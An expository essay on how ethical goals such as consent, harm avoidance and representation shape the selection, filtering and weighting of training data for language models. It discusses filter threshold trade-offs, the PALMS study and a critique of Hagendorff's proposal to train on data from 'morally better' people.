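# How ethical objectives should govern the selection of training data for AI systems

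## What selecting training data involves and what ethics can ask of it

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. Its tone, its stock of facts and its way of answering a person in trouble come mostly from this training data, not from lines programmers write, so the people who choose the data are also, to some degree, choosing how the system will treat others. They are also deciding whose writing to use, and most of those writers have never heard of the project. An ethical objective is a stated moral goal or limit that the selection should serve or respect, such as "the model must not help anyone build a weapon" or "no private medical records".

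### The stages of training

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example of how training works because its developers published the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the process, which begins with pretraining. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, over up to 5.9 trillion tokens. In midtraining it does the same with 100 billion more carefully chosen tokens, which include a lot of mathematics, code and worked reasoning. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not yet work well as an assistant. In post-training it becomes an assistant by imitating example dialogues, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally receiving rewards for good answers of its own.

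The boundaries between training phases are loose. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that developers use "midtraining" without a standard definition, and defines it loosely as any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually smaller than the first and larger than the second. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes including long worked reasoning, which others had kept for post-training, in every pretraining and midtraining phase. One of ZAYA1-8B's midtraining phases used 1.2 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as Olmo's.

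The stages of training matter for ethics because they limit what each developer can change. Many developers start from a model that somebody else released, and *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) notes that they often cannot see or change its pretraining data. They can only influence the model through post-training, which may not undo the effects of pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) studied reward models, which score answers during post-training so that another model can learn from the scores. Reward models built on Google's Gemma leaned more towards "communion" (roughly, warmth and fellowship) and those built on Meta's Llama more towards "agency" (achievement and power), at sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters. The paper attributes this difference to pretraining data, which is many times larger than preference data. But Gemma and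 Llama differ in more than their data, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has yet traced how the values carry over.

### Collecting, removing, weighting and adding

A curator, meaning whoever assembles the training set, can do four things with data, and the Olmo team did all of them.

Developers can select training data only from what has been collected. They commonly begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2008 and holds only a fraction of the web. The Olmo team also ran its own crawler to collect academic PDFs. The crawler followed websites' crawling instructions, skipped paywalled pages and gathered 238 million documents.

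The team removed duplicates, spam and documents that expose personal information. The rule for personal information involved some moral reasoning. A conference paper and a bank statement can both give a person's name and employer, so a search for names and employers would treat them alike. The team instead asked whether a type of document is meant for the public. This rule kept papers but removed bank statements, and it took out 4.9% of the PDFs then in the pool.

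Weighting changes how often a text appears in training. Raising the share of a chosen kind of data is called upsampling. In the team's example for web pages, the worst-scoring 40% is removed and the best 5% appears seven times. To set the balance between topics, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them, and calculated which mixture should score best. That mixture had a much larger share of science and software. When the team switched to tests of other skills, the best mixture changed, so whoever picked the tests had a large influence on the training data.

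Adding means including text written for training, which is now mostly synthetic documents written by an AI model. Sources that the team labels synthetic make up more than half of Olmo's midtraining data. One of them, at 5.9 billion tokens, consists of flashcard-style questions made from Reddit posts, so synthetic text can still draw on the words of real people.

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) treats removing and weighting texts as a single operation that assigns each text a whole number. Zero drops the text, one keeps it, and any higher number repeats it. The survey lists reducing bias and toxicity among the common aims of selection, along with better performance and lower cost.

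### Three kinds of ethical objective

Some objectives concern how the finished system behaves. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* describes a project to make a model answer in line with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Experts found suitable questions, wrote and checked answers, and assembled pairs of preferred and rejected answers in Arabic and English. Whether a project meets this kind of objective depends on how the model then behaves, not on where the text came from.

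Some ethical objectives concern how the curator got the data and whom its use wrongs. Such a wrong can be done before the model produces any output. *TEDI* (2025), a checklist for dataset documentation, asks whether the people in the data consented, whether they understood what they were agreeing to, and whether they can withdraw later. Consent on paper may still not be enough. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) argues that marginalised groups often have no real power to refuse, and that the people who carry the privacy risk are often not the ones who benefit. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) distinguishes "data subjects", the people in a dataset, from "data subjectees", the people whom the resulting system analyses or affects. Rules about consent protect the first group, while rules about the model's behaviour mostly protect the second.

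Selecting training data also involves deciding who is represented, and how. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) connects skewed data to stereotyping, unequal access to opportunities and worse service for some users. For *Building Better Datasets* (2024), Orr and Crawford interviewed 18 dataset creators. They describe a team that filmed people assembling IKEA furniture, recruited mostly from its own computer science department, and ended up with one woman for every three men. An existing program for detecting body posture did worse on the women, and the team suspected that the program's own training data had too little variety of clothing. However, Orr and Crawford warn that when a system's purpose is to scrutinise a group, collecting more data on that group can deepen the harm.

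### An illustration of the conflict

In a hypothetical case, a curator holds a copy of a public forum where people write about hurting themselves. Some posts describe methods, some are pleas for help in slang that no clinician would use, and some are patient replies from members who have been through the same thing. Many of the writers are young, all use pseudonyms, and none agreed to have their posts used to train an AI system.

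If the curator removes the forum, the model will not learn methods of self-harm from it, and posts people wrote in distress will not become training material. But the model may then miss a user in distress who writes the way forum members write, and it will learn about self-harm from news reports and textbooks rather than from people describing their own experience. If the curator keeps the forum, the model will probably recognise distress better, but the writers lose any say in whether their posts are used. The behaviour objective already conflicts with itself here, because some of the posts that teach methods also help the model recognise distress.

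The obvious compromises are only partial solutions. The curator could upsample the supportive replies, but those quote and answer posts by people who never consented. Asking for permission would be fairer, but the people who reply would probably be the ones who have recovered, so the data would leave out the group in most danger. Synthetic posts would still rely on people like the forum's members, because the model writing them was itself trained on forums like this one. The best compromise depends on facts, such as how much recognition suffers, and on how much weight consent should carry against a benefit to strangers, which testing cannot settle.

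*Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit of three open training corpora, found that their largest web sources were especially rich in user-written content.

Conflicts of this kind also occur in real data. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined which of 3,668 news outlets tell OpenAI's training crawler not to collect their pages. Of the outlets that a media-rating site calls politically neutral, 58% did, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Outlets rated high for factual reporting also blocked the crawler more often (55.4%) than those rated low (3.7%). A developer who does the seemingly decent thing and honours every refusal therefore gets a more partisan and less reliable sample of the news. How much this changes a model is less clear. Some publishers that block other crawlers have licensing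 deals with OpenAI, and the study found no decline when it scored web text for educational quality.

### Why no selection is morally neutral

The argument below is that developers cannot avoid moral questions by selecting data on technical grounds alone.

1. Nobody can train on all text, so somebody has to select.
2. Different selections produce systems that behave differently, and they draw on different people's words.
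3. Some of these differences matter morally, because they affect who gets help, who comes to harm and who is left out.
4. The texts do not settle which selection is best. Choosing takes a standard, and any standard puts some of those outcomes ahead of others.
5. So every selection favours some morally important outcomes over others, whatever the curator had in mind.

The first premise is hard to deny. Even taking everything available, a habit that the AI ethicist Thilo Hagendorff criticises, favours people who publish a lot on pages that crawlers can reach. The second premise is fairly well supported, though the work on reward models shows how difficult it is to attribute a difference in values to the data alone. The third needs only a few clear cases to support it, and the forum would be one.

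Most of the dispute is about the fourth. The idea that a curator could just pick whatever data makes the model most accurate resembles the "value-free ideal" debated by philosophers of science, which holds that moral and political values should stay out of judging whether a hypothesis is true. *Science, Values, and the New Demarcation Problem* (Resnik and Elliott, 2023) reviews the objections to this ideal. An influential one comes from Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that deciding how much evidence is enough means considering how bad a mistake would be. For example, people rightly want more evidence that a drug is safe than that Jupiter's atmosphere has a certain composition.

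Rudner's point also applies to filters, the word lists or classifiers that remove documents. A filter for abusive text will miss some abuse and delete some harmless writing. A stricter setting misses less abuse but deletes more harmless writing, and the two errors harm different people. The same is true of filters described as measuring only "quality". Technical standards can also conflict with each other. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives the example of medical records from an underserved area, which make a dataset more representative but less complete, so the curator has to decide which standard matters more.

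Resnik and Elliott add that the value-free ideal still has defenders. Their case is weaker for training data, however, because they want to keep values out of judgements about what is true, and a training set is something people make for a use, not something true or false.

So the argument holds, but it proves less than people sometimes think. Its five steps don't distinguish a curator who removes racial slurs from one who removes criticism of her employer, since both select by their values. In *The New Demarcation Problem*, Holman and Wilholt (2022) gave a name to the difficulty of separating legitimate from illegitimate influences once we admit that values are present. Resnik and Elliott doubt that anyone will find a single test, and they worry that tying science to the "right" values will reduce public trust in it in a society that disagrees about what those values are.

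Some selections are still more partial than others. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, hold that even taking no position favours the stronger side, but they think neutrality is worth approximating because, as the philosopher Joseph Raz put it, neutrality "can be a matter of degree". A corpus with newspapers from several parties is closer to neutral than one with newspapers from a single party, though neither is fully neutral.

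### What dataset authors say they value

In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) looked for values in the datasets used in computer vision, the field that trains software to interpret images. They identified 487 datasets from 50,694 research papers, then selected the 13 with more than 4,000 citations and a random 100 of the others, in proportion to how many showed faces, bodies or neither. They coded the documentation of these 113 datasets on 95 variables, such as who labelled the images, and separately sorted the passages in which dataset authors say what makes data good.

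"Do Datasets Have Politics?" argues that dataset creators prize efficiency at the expense of care, universality at the expense of context, impartiality at the expense of openness about their own standpoint, and work on models at the expense of work on the data itself. Of 100 datasets that contain people, only five mention an ethics review and only five mention privacy. Of 63 datasets that relied on human labellers, only four report whether the labellers were paid. One team wanted photographs of faces before and after plastic surgery, found that people were unwilling to share them for privacy reasons, and collected them from the web instead. By contrast, the team behind a dataset of children's facial expressions got consent from parents and went through an ethics review.

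The study's weak point is inferring researchers' values from what their papers omit. A team may leave consent out of a conference paper because it never considered the issue or because it ran out of space. The furniture team in Orr and Crawford's interviews wanted to include more women but lacked the resources to recruit them, which is a different failing from not caring. Scheuerman and colleagues cross-checked samples of each other's work but did not measure agreement between independent coders, and they acknowledge that computer vision researchers might describe their own values differently. The datasets they studied contain images and date from 1994 to 2020, so we can infer little from the percentages about the text corpora behind today's language models. The study does establish that readers usually could not have learned from these documents how the dataset creators had treated the people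 in the data.

The following views differ on which kind of objective should take priority. One is that developers should train on the conduct of morally better people, another is that the rights of the people in the data should come first, a third is that developers should add examples and explanations of good conduct, and a fourth is that they should keep harmful material and correct the model's behaviour later. The views also differ on whether anything measurable can represent a moral quality, whether a model never trained on bad material is safer or only more ignorant, and who is entitled to choose.

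## How an ethical objective becomes a selection rule

Using a moral goal to decide which documents to keep usually takes seven steps: state the goal, choose a proxy (something measurable that stands in for the moral quality), score the documents, set a threshold or weight, apply the rule, test the trained model, and revise. The six steps after the first also involve moral judgments, though they can look like pure engineering, and any of them can lead the selection away from the goal.

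### Stating the goal and choosing a proxy

Gradient Institute's *Practical Challenges for Ethical AI* (2019), an Australian white paper, argues that designers must explicitly write any moral consideration into an AI system's objectives, data or constraints, because the system takes account of nothing else. If a bank tells a system to maximise profit on loans, and refusing everyone from a racial minority would raise profit, the system will refuse them. The paper supports its argument with reasoning and examples, not with an experiment of its own.

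Choosing whether to treat an ethical requirement as an objective or a constraint is itself a moral decision, because curators can trade objectives against each other. If consent is one objective among several, a large enough gain in recognising distress could justify including the self-harm forum from the previous section, but if consent is a constraint, the forum stays out however useful it is. Recording this choice in a purpose statement before collecting any data at least makes it harder to change later.

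Written goals also leave things out. In a hypothetical example from the white paper, a call centre's rules forbid giving customers extra time to pay a bill. When a pensioner who has just paid for her partner's funeral calls to ask for more time, a human operator would probably bend the rule, but a system that has only the written rule won't. A curator who copies an existing content policy into a filter runs the same risk, since the policy may have been tolerable only because moderators knew when to ignore it.

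The next step is to choose a proxy for the objective. The Gradient Institute describes a US health programme that chose patients for special care by predicting the cost of their treatment. At the same predicted cost, Black patients were sicker than white patients, probably because poorer access to care had kept their past costs down. The programme therefore turned down Black patients more often than equally sick white patients, although its designers had expected cost to be a fair measure of need.

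Deleting the sensitive information doesn't solve this. If designers remove the gender column from job applications, a system can still infer gender from other details. It may also treat a woman's years at home with small children like a man's years of unemployment, and without the column nobody can check whether it does. Filtering text with a word list has a similar weakness. The filter might delete a clinic's advice page that uses the word "suicide" and keep a forum post that describes a method in slang.

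### Scoring the documents

Albalak and colleagues define the aim of data selection as making a trained model do well on some objective, but the "utility function" usually scores one document at a time. The difficulty is that somebody has to assume that training on high-scoring documents will produce a model that does well on the objective.

One survey describes several ways to score a document for harmful content. A curator can check the document's web address against a blocklist, look for banned words, or run a classifier trained on labelled examples. A less common method trains a small language model only on harmful text and then measures how well it predicts each new document. The curator treats documents the model predicts poorly as clean, which assumes that all harmful text resembles the harmful text already collected.

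Labeling data for a classifier involves more moral judgments than the finished dataset shows. In *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, Zeng and Mai (2026) merged three collections of moral judgments into 421,662 examples. One collection had ratings from 1 to 5 under several ethical theories. They converted 1 and 2 to "wrong" and 4 and 5 to "right", and discarded every 3, which removed the cases people found hardest to judge. Another collection paired an action with a less pleasant alternative. They labeled the more pleasant option as morally correct, which a strict hedonist might accept but most people would not.

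When a collection lacked a type of label, Zeng and Mai used a classifier to add it. The classifier's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 at best, was 0.97 for judgments about virtue but only 0.79 for common-sense morality. A second classifier, which gave ratings from 0 to 4 on themes such as care and loyalty, got the exact rating 54% of the time and came within one point 96% of the time. These error rates may be fine for research, but the first classifier was weakest on everyday morality, which is most of what an assistant has to deal with.

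### Weights and thresholds

Once each document has a score, the rule turns it into a weight. Suppose documents occur in the pool with probability p(x), and the rule gives each one a weight w(x), from 0 for removal to above 1 for upsampling. The model then trains on

q(x) = p(x)w(x) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(x)w(x) over the whole pool, which makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Because of Z, changing the weight of some documents changes the share of all the others. Suppose supportive replies make up 1% of a pool and the curator gives them a weight of 7, leaving everything else at 1. Then Z is 0.99 + 0.07 = 1.06. The replies rise to 6.6% of the training data, and the share of everything else falls by almost 6%. Albalak and colleagues warn that a model can get worse at whatever shrinks. If p(x) is zero, no weight can raise it, so a community that has never written online stays absent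 until somebody adds text from it to the pool.

Suppose a pool of 1,000,000 documents contains 1% harmful documents. A filter meant to remove them catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest of the pool.

- It removes 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful documents.
- It also removes 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless ones.
- Of the 58,500 documents removed, about 85% were harmless.
- Of the 941,500 that remain, 1,000 are harmful, so the harmful share falls from 1% to about 0.11%.

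A developer could honestly advertise either of the last two results. The filter removes nine tenths of the harmful documents, but most of the documents it deletes are harmless. Harmless documents outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on them leads to many wrong deletions.

The curator can move the threshold, the score above which the filter deletes a document. The middle row below shows the filter just described, and the other two rows show invented but plausible settings for it.

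| Setting | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Harmful documents left | Harmless documents lost | Harmful share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70% | 1% | 3,000 | 9,900 | 0.31% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 1,000 | 49,500 | 0.11% |
| Strict | 97% | 15% | 300 | 148,500 | 0.04% |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting removes about 20 harmless documents for each extra harmful one caught, and moving from middle to strict removes about 141. Whether the strict setting is justified depends on what the documents contain. Losing 141 chemistry pages may be well worth it to remove one document with instructions for making a nerve agent, but losing 141 harmless documents to remove one that contains swearing would be absurd.

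Let s be the probability that a document is harmful, H how bad it is to keep a harmful document, and L how bad it is to delete a harmless one. Deleting the document is better when sH is greater than (1 − s)L, or equivalently when s is greater than L / (L + H). A curator who deletes everything above 0.5 is treating the two mistakes as equally bad, while one who deletes everything above 0.05 is treating keeping a harmful document as 19 times worse than deleting a harmless one. Every threshold implies a ratio between H and L, even if the curator picked a round number without thinking about it.

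The calculation assumes that the score is a true probability, but on common-sense morality the confidence of Zeng and Mai's classifier differed from its accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. It also counts every harmful document as equally harmful, though one set of working instructions for making a weapon may do more harm than a thousand insults.

### A proposal to select by values

A harm score is a single number, so it can't show which values a curator may want a model to lean towards or away from. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a selection rule based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts human values into ten kinds, including power, benevolence, tradition and security. Each document gets a number for each value, and the ten numbers give its position in a "value space". The curator picks a target position, keeps the documents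 within a set distance of it, and reduces the number of documents that reinforce the unwanted orientation. The rule doesn't specify what to do with documents that are far from the target but push in no particular direction, such as a boiler manual.

This rule remains untested. Zhang and colleagues tried to shift models' values with methods that take less computation than retraining: prompts, step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. They reserve retraining on selected documents for values that none of these methods can shift. In their two test models, only one case qualified, the value of tradition in Qwen2.5-7B. They report a 100% match rate for this category, but a match means only that these methods failed again on a second dataset. They did not carry out the retraining, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

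Finding a document's position is also a problem, because the method was built for survey answers, where "very important" scores 1 and "not at all important" scores 0. A history of a dictatorship can describe power at length without recommending it. A rule that can't distinguish describing power from recommending it would delete histories that warn against dictatorship along with propaganda.

Even the survey version seems unreliable in places. Zhang and colleagues had five language models label each question with the values it concerns. All five labeled a question about the importance of friends with stimulation and conformity, and the researchers treat this agreement as a sign of high confidence. But they define benevolence as concern for the welfare of people close to us, which seems to fit friendship much better.

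Selecting texts near a single point could also make models' answers more uniform. Of 21 models the paper profiles, 11 already varied less in their answers than the least varied national population in the survey data. Training on such texts would probably narrow the range further. That might suit a company that wants a predictable assistant, but it is an odd result for a method that starts from the diversity of human values.

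### Judging a document by its effect

Toxicity scores and value maps both judge a document by what is in it. The alternative is to measure what training on the document does to a model. Albalak and colleagues describe several methods:

- Data Shapley borrows an idea from game theory. It compares a model's performance with and without a given document, across many different subsets of the data, and averages the difference.
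- Datamodels predict how a model will answer a given question from the list of documents in its training set.
- TRAK estimates which training documents mattered most to a particular answer.
- LESS works with gradients, which show how training on a text would adjust the model's internal numbers. It picks the documents whose adjustments most resemble those from a small set of target examples.

In the forum case, a content filter may well flag a plea for help because it mentions self-harm. Measuring the effect of training on such pleas could show that they help models recognise distress better, which would be a reason to keep them. Conversely, harmless-looking text can shift a model's conduct in ways that no reader would predict.

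For objectives about behaviour, an example's measured effect on the model is closer to what the curator cares about than its content is. But measuring that effect takes a lot of compute, and the results can mislead. If a pool holds a thousand similar pleas, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each looks worthless even though removing all of them would do damage. Measured effects are also harder to dispute than content rules, since a forum member can more easily contest the claim that their post names a method than a score of −0.003.

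Measuring documents' effects on a model still relies on a proxy, because somebody has to make a moral judgment when writing the test or the target examples, instead of when assessing the documents. Neither filtering by content nor measuring effects can show whether a post's writer agreed to its use, so checking consent requires a record of where the post came from. For behaviour objectives, a sensible compromise would be to filter the whole pool by content, then measure the effects of large groups of documents that the filter is unsure about.

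### Applying the rule and testing the model

A selection rule that works in one setting can fail in another. Albalak and colleagues give the example of filters that delete very short documents. Chinese needs fewer characters than English to express the same thing, so applying a minimum length chosen for English to every language would be unfair to Chinese, because it would remove good text.

Developers often choose weights in small trial runs, but the same weights can cause heavy repetition in a full run. If a trial of 50 billion tokens uses a small collection once, a run of 1 trillion tokens with the same weights uses it 20 times. Models memorise text more readily when it is repeated. Repeating encyclopaedia articles is mostly wasteful, but if the forum's posts are repeated, the model might reproduce someone's account of a traumatic experience.

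Only a test of the trained model can show whether the rule achieved its goal. Many developers skip this test or don't publish the results. Albalak and colleagues found that many reports on filtering "biased" data give little detail about the filter and no measurement of its effect on the model.

Zeng and Mai tested their weights by mixing their moral examples with general instruction data in different proportions and training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on each mixture. The average score on general tasks stayed between 70.8 and 71.2. On a test of values, the model scored 0.8485 with no moral data, peaked at 0.8521 with 10%, and fell to 0.8378 with 70%. They could not score the model trained on moral data alone, because it did not answer in the required format.

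These results don't establish that 10% is the right proportion of moral data. The gain over using no moral data is only 0.0036, with a single training run per mixture, and Zeng and Mai say they are not conclusive. The test also measures whether a model is consistent, not whether its values are good. The model states whether it agrees with a value, then chooses between two actions, and passes if its choice matches its stated view. A model that rejects helping others and then chooses the unhelpful action therefore passes.

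### PALMS, an early attempt at the whole sequence

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, went through the whole sequence at OpenAI, using GPT-3. They wrote new texts instead of filtering old ones. Their procedure had seven steps:

1. Choose sensitive topics. They picked eight, including health, abuse, relationships and terrorism.
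2. Describe the behaviour they wanted on each. On health, for instance, the model should not diagnose or prescribe.
3. Write questions that would bring out this behaviour.
4. Write answers that show it.
5. Fine-tune the model on the questions and answers.
6. Evaluate it.
7. Revise and repeat.

The dataset had only 80 questions, with answers of 40 to 340 words. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history and technology, and ten targeted topics the model had handled badly. One of the ten asks how to cover a scar after being hit by a spouse. The answer does not address the scar, but says that the person seems worried for their safety and gives the number of a domestic violence hotline. One of the researchers wrote the first set of answers herself, but the model's output was poor, so the team hired a professional writer.

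To check whether good prose alone could explain the improvement, the researchers trained control models on 100 extracts from books and Wikipedia articles. They asked every model 40 new questions, and three raters, who did not know which model had written each answer, scored from 1 to 5 how well it matched the intended position. For the largest model, the average rose from 3.20 to 4.56 on health and from 2.55 to 4.35 on human characteristics such as beauty, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. Automatic toxicity scores also fell, with the control models in between, so good writing helped a little and the chosen values helped more. The largest model lost little ability, staying within one percentage point of its old score on most of 18 tests.

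The raters judged whether answers matched positions that Solaiman and Dennison had written based on US law and human rights law. High scores therefore show that the data moved the model towards the goal, but they do not show whether the goal was right.

Some answers were also worse than their scores indicate. In one test question, a child describes sexual abuse by a teacher. The retrained model correctly called it grooming and suggested telling the police or another adult, but it also told the child to be "very grateful" for having a choice. Solaiman and Dennison call this actively harmful. They chose the example because its rating was close to the topic average of 3.93 out of 5.

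The experiment also bears on the Gradient Institute's argument. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had nothing similar in the training set, yet the answers improved. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the 80 examples drew out attitudes GPT-3 had already picked up in pretraining. If so, a language model can act on moral considerations that nobody wrote down for it, which the Gradient Institute did not foresee in its 2019 white paper. The argument still holds for the simpler programs that select the data. A word-list filter, for example, has no pretraining to draw on and deletes any text that matches.

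Solaiman and Dennison also note that their method could in theory support nearly any position, because GPT-3's pretraining data is so broad. They suggest a comparison with a dataset of opposite values but did not run one.

PALMS is now mainly of historical interest. Developers now use much larger sets of examples, and Anthropic derives training examples from a written constitution. But the disagreement over the method's cost is still relevant. Solaiman and Dennison call it relatively cheap, while *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) says it takes a lot of labour, time and money, and urges attention to the values of the engineers, writers and raters involved. Both are right, because eighty answers cost almost nothing compared with pretraining, but producing a separate set for each culture that uses the model, with writers and raters from that culture, would be a huge undertaking.

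Solaiman and Dennison completed one round of revision, and their procedure allows the next round to start by revising the answers, the questions or the description of the desired behaviour. Revising the description deserves some suspicion because the raters' instructions come from it. A developer whose model keeps failing can therefore raise its scores either by improving the data or by making the description less demanding.

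## The case for training on the conduct of morally better people

The selection rules described so far select texts by what they contain or how they change a model. In *Linking Human And Machine Behavior*, Hagendorff (2021) proposes judging the people whose behaviour the data records. He argues that a system trained on records of human behaviour tends to repeat that behaviour, so developers should use data from the people who are most competent or "morally versed" for the task, rather than from everyone.

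Hagendorff's paper reports no experiment, such as a comparison between the behaviour of a system trained on selected people and one trained on everybody. He bases his case on reasoning, five sketched applications and other people's research into personality and behaviour. The only earlier proposal of this kind that he found was a magazine article about putting AI on a "data diet".

### How the scheme works

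Hagendorff objects to what he calls the ideology of "n = all", the belief that more data always makes a better system. A system that learns from everyone learns the average behavior of a whole population, including reckless drivers and bullies. He wants developers to train on a selected part of the data, and thinks this is feasible because data is abundant and some methods learn well from small datasets.

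Developers of medical AI already select for expertise. They ask doctors rather than crowd workers to label X-ray images, because doctors know how to read them. Hagendorff asks why developers in other fields shouldn't select for expertise too, including moral expertise.

For each application he fills in the same four items:

1. The machine behaviour that developers should aim for.
2. The sources of behavioural data.
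3. The "states and traits" of people that software can track, such as mood, age or impulsiveness.
4. The data that counts as good, given those traits.

The third item makes the proposal unusual. Class, education and personality influence how people use their devices, and software can guess many of these traits from browsing histories, typing patterns or profile pictures. Companies already make such guesses to sell things, and Hagendorff wants to use the same tools to decide whose behaviour a machine should learn.

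### Driving and writing

A self-driving car should avoid crashes when overtaking, following other cars, cornering and stopping. It learns from video and sensor recordings labelled with the right response to each situation. These labels are expensive, so some carmakers treat whatever their customers do at the wheel as the right response. The car records how the driver steers, brakes and accelerates, and links this to footage of the road.

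Accident research links crashes to being young, male, aggressive, impulsive or inexperienced, and also to low income and poor mental health. Hagendorff thinks software could detect many of these traits and combine them with cues from inside the car, such as pedal pressure, head movements, speaker volume and verbal outbursts. Developers would then drop or downgrade recordings from risky drivers. The good data would come from experienced, calm drivers who react quickly, keep their distance and look around, and who "tend to be female". Traffic psychologists would help design the classification.

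For text generation, Hagendorff wants a chatbot that writes well without insulting people, breaking social norms or repeating prejudices. The training texts would come from books, news, scientific papers, websites and forum posts. He would track traits of the writers, including their education, occupation and intelligence, how often they press backspace, and how long they wait before posting. He would also consider where a text appeared and whether anyone reviewed it. He expects lay people's writing to be worse than that of journalists, authors and scientists, with more slang, abuse and strong bias. He would therefore limit the training set to texts that have passed through publishers or peer review, are cited by other texts, or come from people with excellent language skills. He admits that ordinary people's writing can make a chatbot sound more natural, and says the choice depends on what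 the chatbot is for.

The case is weaker for text than for driving. A public web archive doesn't record keystrokes, so most developers could judge only the writing and the publisher. In the self-harm forum from the first section, the replies that show patience are unedited and full of slang, yet they are probably the best examples of kindness in the pool. Filters for edited prose also tend to favour writing from richer areas, as a later section shows.

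His other three applications follow the same pattern. Search engines would learn less from the clicks of people who use extremist search terms, visit poor websites or make many typing errors. Social media platforms would learn from slow, reflective users with more education and moderate views. Online shops would train their recommendations on customers who care about health and the environment.

### Biasing data on purpose

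Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, take the idea further by proposing to introduce bias deliberately, so that a model learns "the world as it should be" rather than the world as it is. Researchers usually try to remove bias from data or correct the model afterwards. Fabi and Hagendorff argue that the term "debiasing" suggests a neutrality nobody can achieve, and that excluding bad examples deals with the cause of bad machine behaviour, while later corrections treat the symptoms.

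Hagendorff and Fabi reuse four of the five applications and again report no experiment on ethical selection. They call the paper a "first and tentative step". The subtitle of the 2022 version included "cognitive and ethical machine biases", but the subtitle of the journal version, *Why we need biased AI* (2024), mentions only cognitive biases.

This approach is limited because selecting and weighting data cannot add conduct that the data lacks. If even the most considerate drivers in a city routinely block the cycle lane, a car trained on their driving will block it too, even if it is otherwise considerate. To show a model better conduct than any on record, somebody has to write or stage examples of it.

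### Testing the argument

Put as generously as possible, the argument runs as follows:

1. A system trained on records of behaviour will tend to behave in similar ways.
2. For most tasks, some people behave better than others.
3. Developers can identify the better behaviour from the data, or from traits of the people who produced it.
4. The better part of the data is large and varied enough to train a capable system.
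5. Developers should prefer a system that behaves better, unless building it wrongs somebody.
6. So developers should train on the better part of the data, unless doing so wrongs somebody.

Few people would dispute that some drivers are better than others. The other steps need more support.

Good conduct is easiest to recognise in driving, because crashes and near misses give a check that doesn't depend on anyone's theory of virtue. It is harder to recognise in shopping. A customer who buys expensive organic food may just be rich, while someone who wears the same coat for fifteen years does less damage to the environment and leaves almost no data. On social media, how quickly someone responds is a poor guide to how good their conduct is, because a person who instantly replies "I'm coming over" to a desperate friend is acting on impulse, and a propagandist may spend all afternoon writing a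 lie.

Hagendorff points out that personality psychologists already treat one end of each scale as better, and he takes this as evidence of an unspoken consensus about values. On the widely used five-factor model, the preferred traits are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. But being outgoing or free of anxiety doesn't make someone morally better, so a rule for selecting training data based on these scales would partly favor people who are pleasant company.

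Sex is a poor stand-in for safe driving when the car has already recorded how each person drives. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 men and 50 of 1,000 women drive dangerously. Keeping only the women removes 100 dangerous drivers and 900 safe ones, which lowers the dangerous share from 7.5% to 5%. A rule based on the driving itself that catches 80% of dangerous drivers and wrongly flags 4% of safe ones would remove 120 dangerous drivers and only 74 safe ones, which lowers the share to about 1.7%.

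Hagendorff says that people largely inherit their social position and that injustice can affect it. He also cites research showing that richer and better-educated people use the internet differently. This supports his claim that background shapes data, but it also means that using education and income to filter for "good" data traces may select for privilege. The proposal is much stronger if developers drop these traits and select on conduct alone.

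The 2020 preprint said that people's behaviour "becomes" machine behaviour. The 2021 version describes the influence as indirect, which is more accurate. For example, a careful driver rarely drifts towards the kerb, so her recordings contain few examples of how to get back. If a car trained to copy her makes one small error, it enters a situation its data hardly covers. Training a car to drive safely may therefore require some recordings of bad situations, chosen for how the driver got out of them.

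Good conduct also depends on who is acting. A woman who tells a grieving stranger "I lost my brother too" may be offering real comfort, but a chatbot that has learned from her to write the same sentence is lying.

Olmo's developers selected web pages carefully but still trained on trillions of tokens, far more than peer-reviewed papers and published books by admirable people could supply. Strict selection of people therefore suits the later training stages, which use less data. In pretraining, a developer could upsample the preferred texts and keep everyone else's.

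A fair experiment would train three driving systems on equal amounts of data: one on data from randomly chosen drivers, one from drivers chosen by their traits, and one from drivers chosen by how they drove. Testing all three in the same simulator, including on how they recover from mistakes, would show whether selecting drivers helps and whether traits add anything.

### Hagendorff's objections to himself

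Hagendorff considers seven objections to his proposal: that it ranks people, is paternalistic, lacks transparency, invades privacy, relies on inaccurate guesses, discriminates, and conflicts with commercial interests.

He acknowledges that marketers who sort customers into "targets" and "waste" show the danger of ranking people. He replies that he would rank behaviour and traits, not individuals as such, and that ethics already involves judging behaviour. He thinks ordinary moral intuitions can guide the ranking in most cases because few people contest the value of kindness or self-control. That is plausible for kindness, but his lists also count typing errors and low education against people, which few moral intuitions support.

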